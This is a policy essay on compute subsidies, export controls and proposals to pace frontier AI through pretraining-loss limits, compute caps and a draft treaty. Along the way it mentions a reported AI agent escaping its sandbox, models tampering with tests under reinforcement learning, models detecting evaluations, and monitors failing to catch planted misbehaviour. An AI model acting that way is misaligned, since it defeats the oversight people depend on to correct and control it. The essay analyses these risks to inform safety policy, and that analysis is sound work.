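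A government has to weigh the benefits of denying compute to rivals against lost sales, damaged alliances and the risk of helping foreign suppliers. One member of Congress passed on to the Bureau of Industry and Security a constituent's complaint that products from other countries, including China, would replace American goods. Williams (2026) suggests in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of prioritising the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The US could lose influence despite having the best model if most of the world builds on Chinese ones.

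On premise 6, the controls have a clear basis in American law, because Congress gave the bureau its authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. People in Malaysia and Brazil had no say in that law, although it affects which chips they can buy.

### What is public compute for?

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, recommended expanding the country's public AI supercomputers at least twentyfold by 2030, citing expected growth in the computing power AI needs. This argument relies on the trend in compute and doesn't depend on any particular scaling curve.

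The European Commission appealed to scale more directly in its plan to use a €20 billion fund to support up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It said the gigafactories would let European scientists and companies develop "the most advanced very large models". Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 100,000 such chips in one data centre in Memphis by September 2024.

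Neither plan is large enough to keep up with the leading companies. Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, while the largest training runs have been growing fivefold. The British target for 2030 is 420 "AI exaflops", or 4.2 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second at full speed. Suppose real work achieves a fifth of that:

| Use of all Britain's public AI compute in 2030 | Training compute | Time needed |
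|---|---|---|
| The 255 models in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* | At most 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 5 minutes |
| One of the largest models of early 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 weeks |
| The largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 75 years |

Britain's plan is far too small to train a leading model, and a scaling law helps to show why. It looks much better as a way to give researchers access to compute, because university researchers can study training methods, test models for dangerous behaviour and work on problems in medicine without training anything close to the largest models. The evidence for this kind of subsidy would be how many good projects can't get computing time, and what researchers achieve when they get it.

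A government may instead want independence, so that hospitals and public services keep running if a foreign company cuts off access or raises its prices. For that, it mainly needs a good enough model and the chips to run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), so one copy would fit in the memory of roughly 10 to 20 H200 chips, depending on how many bits each parameter uses. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026, a delay that most public services could tolerate.

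Building a data centre in Europe doesn't make Europe independent if the data centre needs a steady supply of American chips. The US Diffusion rule would have put several EU members, including Poland and Portugal, under tighter limits on buying those chips than France or Germany. The rule is a better argument for European chips and secure supply contracts than any scaling law.

The US federal government mostly supports data centres by making them easier to build. A July 2025 executive order sped up permits, opened federal land to large projects and provided for loans, grants and tax incentives. The administration's AI plan, released the same day, argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The think tank IFP still wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America.

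The case for federal help is strongest where companies can't solve a problem themselves, such as slow permits or a shortage of transmission lines. The case for giving them money is weaker, because they are already spending heavily. To justify a subsidy, officials need to show that it leads to data centres that companies wouldn't otherwise build, and that the public gains more from them than it pays in taxes and higher electricity bills.

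## Do scaling laws justify limits on how far models may advance?

Governments use subsidies and export controls to influence who leads in AI. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing limits that would hold back all leading developers, including themselves, until people can better understand and control what those developers build. People in the field call this pacing, which means deliberately delaying AI of a given capability. OpenAI's proposal depends on a loss curve more directly than export controls or compute thresholds do.

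### Two weeks of proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for pacing in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, points out that this left an obvious question open, namely how anyone would measure the pace. On November 22, Pachocki proposed log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. He published OpenAI's own figures, measured on its internal code, and linked them to what the models could do:

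| Model | Loss | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and maths |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open maths problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach top scores on any test of particular tasks, while loss has stayed informative for years. He also felt some urgency after OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, when solutions to long-standing maths problems soon appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself as early as 2027. Work on monitoring models and on alignment (making them pursue the goals people intend) would probably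 not advance as fast.

He therefore proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects today's methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

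The next window may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in just over six. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, this would take roughly three years.

On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They did not consider alignment sufficient, because even a perfectly aligned system vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control." As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants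 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed down voluntarily. According to Constantin, OpenAI temporarily stopped training or testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for training). Altman and Brockman said this had carried "a real competitive cost". On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Neither company used a loss figure to decide when to stop.

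Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. His main aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors) without human oversight. He considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute. This makes sense because loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which a count of arithmetic operations misses. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

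### What a loss limit leaves out

Kaplan's first objection is hard to dispute, and Pachocki had already raised it. Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable than GPT-4o while their loss barely changed. Ivanov estimated that stopping all progress in loss would at most halve the speed of AI progress, if leading companies' models behave like the open-weight models in his comparison. The estimate is uncertain, with between 35% and 75% of the current pace remaining. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies under a cap would move people and chips from pretraining to whatever they could still improve.

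Developers could also run more copies of a model at once, which a limit on loss would not restrict. In a podcast released on December 6, Altman called swarms of AI agents an additional dimension of scaling, according to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). He described ten thousand agents working on the same problem without a leader and dropping an approach as soon as one of them finds a better one.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider an even worse possibility in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That researcher could then help build still more capable systems without anyone crossing the loss limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal because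 they think this objection shows only that a loss limit is incomplete, and that developers could add further limits once they had a working standard. Ivanov similarly argues that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing.

That reply is less convincing against Kaplan's third objection, because a cap could do harm if it pushed companies towards reinforcement learning, a more dangerous kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns a high score, which can include fooling the scorer. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that more reinforcement learning makes alignment worse, though he thinks Kaplan relies too much on alignment scores as evidence. Kaplan calls this evidence only suggestive.

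A limit would therefore need at least one more measure, preferably one that a company can't escape by moving effort from one stage of training to another. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggested three candidates: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

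### One ruler for every company

OpenAI and Anthropic can't yet compare their models' losses because each company uses its own test data and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

Suppose two companies' models predict a 400-character passage equally well, with the negative logarithms of the probabilities adding up to 80 for each model. If the first company splits the passage into 100 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.80. If the second splits it into 125, its loss is 0.64. A rule against losses below 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first, even though their models predict equally well.

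Dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters, solves this problem. Both models then have a loss of 0.20 per character. In reply to Davidmanheim, several OpenAI employees said that such an adjustment was easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Ivanov easily made this adjustment for 19 open-weight models. Larsen and colleagues also think an independent body could easily assemble a shared set of test data. So this objection is a good reason to reject a limit stated in OpenAI's current units, but a weak reason to reject limits on loss altogether.

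A harder problem is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The table compares two possible floors for the loss on OpenAI's code, using the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit.

| Floor | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Share removed by reaching 0.70 | Extra compute needed with the same recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 13% | 2.5-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 38% | 21-fold |

A step of 0.06 may therefore be minor or enormous. If developers set limits at equal intervals, each step could allow a much larger advance than the one before. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about this because they think there are good reasons to slow down now, whatever the floor turns out to be. This reasoning supports a first limit but doesn't help developers decide where to set the second.

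### The model that never writes "Z"

Companies normally want a low loss, but under a cap, a company would benefit from a high measured loss, as long as its model remained just as useful. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter "Z". It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. Because loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the actual tokens, a single "Z" in the test data makes its loss infinite, even though the model could be brilliant at nearly everything.

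An auditor would spot this at once, but a company could inflate its model's loss more subtly. Since loss is an average, a few very bad predictions can raise it noticeably. If a company made its model 22,000 times less likely to predict one token in every hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by about 10, and the average would rise by 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.66 would then appear to have a loss of 0.76, a difference equal to about eight months of OpenAI's recent progress.

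Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and datasets. Auditors could also train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. In the case of the missing letter, a little ordinary text would probably be enough. Larsen and colleagues worry more about ambiguous cases. A company might have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, fill in missing words, or split text in an unusual way. Any of these could raise the model's loss on the standard test, and an auditor could not easily tell whether that was the purpose.

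Companies could also game other measures to some degree. Kaplan says they could game a capability index, but would lose more by doing so. That is plausible, since a model that deliberately fails benchmarks also looks worse to customers, who hardly care about its pretraining loss. But Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Both agree that sabotage is possible, so a limit on loss needs either inspectors or companies that want it to work.

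### Progress that piles up

A cap on loss would stop companies from using better pretraining methods to build stronger models, but not from looking for such methods. Researchers call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. Suppose companies respect a limit of 0.70 for 18 months, while the compute available for the largest runs grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. By the end, a company could train a model with the equivalent of 58 times as much compute (15 to the power of 1.5). With the exponent of 0.050 from the 2020 study, this would lower the loss from 0.70 to about 0.57 in a single training run.

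Without the cap, companies would have made the same progress in several steps, with time to notice problems at each one. Someone could also steal or leak the unused methods, and a developer that had never accepted the limit could use them immediately.

Larsen and colleagues regard this as one of the proposal's main faults but not a fatal one. An overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents. Developers might also keep the limit permanently or relax it gradually. In the example, they could move it from 0.70 to 0.67 and study the results before going further. Larsen and colleagues add that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, but they would be much more enthusiastic about the proposal if the limit also covered research into better pretraining methods.

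### Limiting research or compute instead

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than a set share of their compute to make models more capable. In its illustration, a company that isn't pacing itself uses 64% of its compute for such research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Under a limit, the company would move most of the 64% to serving customers and to safety.

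Each company would keep a log of every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Classification is the weak point because research that makes a model's reasoning easier to follow, for example, may also make the model reason better. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

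Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI can improve itself, by one year. A simple check uses Parrack's estimate for Forethought that 3.5 times as much compute makes research 1.9 times as fast. By that estimate, cutting the share from 66% (including customer work that feeds back into training) to 15% would make research about half as fast, so an explosion that would otherwise have been a year away would be about two years away. The calculation ignores growth in the total number of chips, so it may overstate the delay. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want people to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

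One option they name is an international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing thresholds in Europe and the United States only trigger extra duties. The proposed ban would start at well under a hundredth of the compute that the largest runs had probably used by early 2026, and less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3.

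The treaty relies on the scaling-law prediction that, with the recipe fixed, a developer that can't increase compute can't lower the loss by much. Using the 2020 exponent, a hundredfold cut in compute raises the loss by 26%, for instance from 0.76 to 0.96, which is worse than GPT-4's. But if better methods keep reducing the compute needed threefold each year, they will offset that cut in just over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and members would track chips to make sure nobody trains in secret.

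| Proposal | What it limits | What can still improve | What builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Loss, and other measures not yet chosen | Later training and swarms of agents, unless the other measures cover them | Unused training methods |
| Larsen and Dean's 15% cap | Compute for capabilities research | Every capability, but more slowly | Chips that a company could switch back to research |
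| MIRI's draft treaty | Training compute and research | Uses of existing models | Any chips and methods that members keep in secret |

Broader proposals require more authority. OpenAI, or any other company, can limit its own models immediately, but only governments could impose the treaty, which would restrict what scientists in many countries may study.

### From a falling curve to a stopping point

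None of these objections affects the scaling law. The loss will probably keep falling if developers keep adding compute and improving their methods. But Pachocki's argument also depends on the claims that important new abilities will arrive as the loss falls and that people will struggle to control a model that has them.

For the first part, he relies on the pattern in OpenAI's record. The pattern is real but weaker than it looks in the table of losses. He matched abilities to losses after seeing the models, so he didn't risk being wrong. Reinforcement learning also contributed to the gains, and GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 at nearly the same loss. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published the figures, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where. Pachocki concedes that he can't predict them for the next window either, writing, "I don't know what those capabilities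 will be".

A scaling curve doesn't show where to set a limit on models. Nothing in the data shows that a model with a loss of 0.70 is safer than one with a loss of 0.69, or more dangerous than one with a loss of 0.75. An arbitrary number may be tolerable for a rule that only requires a company to notify a regulator, because a mistake would impose little burden. A rule that stops development imposes a heavy burden, so its supporters need better evidence that models beyond the limit are dangerous.

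Tying the limit to monitoring partly avoids this problem. If people could reliably see what a model was doing and stop it, they would have less need to know its abilities in advance. The argument then requires only that more capable models be harder to monitor, which researchers can test on existing models. Tying the limit to monitoring also gives developers a reason to lift it, which a numerical limit alone doesn't.

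The milestone is still vague, however. Pachocki asks for a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring without saying how well it would have to work. Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a conditional pause could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for, or companies could end the pause by accepting weak evidence.

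### Does ignorance favour waiting?

The argument for a limit is most persuasive as an argument from precaution. Under the best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, the principle means that not knowing what a model at 0.70 could do is a reason to prepare before building it.

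Altman now makes a similar argument. On the podcast, he described himself as an accelerationist by nature who had reached this conclusion with regret, and said he cared more about whether people would keep control of the future. He was not very confident that humanity would be fine if companies let AI fully improve itself today. A year earlier, he would have insisted that no machine could prove an encryption scheme unbreakable, but after seeing OpenAI's latest internal models he no longer trusts such intuitions. Davidmanheim goes further and thinks that, given the high risk and deep uncertainty, all training should stop until there are agreed rules.

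Not knowing what a model will be able to do is not by itself a reason for or against limits, since the model might cure diseases as easily as cause a disaster. The argument for limits depends on which mistake can be reversed. Developers who wait unnecessarily can build the model later and still get most of the benefit, but if they lose control of it, they may never get a second chance. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

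Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being unsafe. It is worth 100 if it is safe and does 1,000 in damage if it isn't. Waiting a year means losing 10.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78 |
| Wait, find out whether it is safe, and build only if it is | 0.98 × 100 − 10 = 88 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 78 − 10 = 68 |

Waiting is the best of the three choices if developers use the time to learn whether the model is safe, and the worst if they don't. The case for a limit therefore depends heavily on how much safety research can achieve during the delay, and Stein-Perlman doubts it can achieve much. He still wants AI development to slow, but would rather limit compute for research than the models themselves. If the chance of disaster were much higher, never building the model would be better than all three choices. MIRI takes roughly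 this position until someone shows that superintelligence can be safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle can forbid everything, because both acting and not acting carry risks. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and if better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 100,000 preventable deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and compared slowing AI to a form of murder. Altman and Brockman accept part of the argument, calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" even as they ask for limits. Supporters of a limit can reply that losing control would affect everyone alive and everyone born later, so a small chance of it may outweigh even very large benefits. But they have to argue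 for that probability, and the benefits of an unknown model are as hard to estimate as its dangers.

A second objection is that a country that pauses could fall behind its rivals. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by roughly three to eight months. If American companies stood still for a year and Chinese ones kept up their pace, China would finish the year four to nine months ahead. But Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they have learned partly from the outputs of American models. The objection is strong against a long pause by one country, but it has little force against a pause of a few weeks, like Anthropic's, or a limit that both countries accept and can verify,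 which is what MIRI proposes.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, question whether there is enough evidence of danger to justify drastic measures. They prefer to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient, for example by strengthening cyber defences, because these steps help even if superintelligence never arrives. OpenAI's sandbox escape is some evidence against their view, but one incident can't show how the risk changes as models improve. Researchers could plant the same misbehaviour in models with losses of 0.91, 0.80 and 0.76, and measure how often monitors catch it. If detection fell from 95% to 90% and then to 70%, developers would have a specific reason to stop before loss reaches 0.70. If it stayed at 95%, Pachocki would have a much weaker case for a limit at that point.
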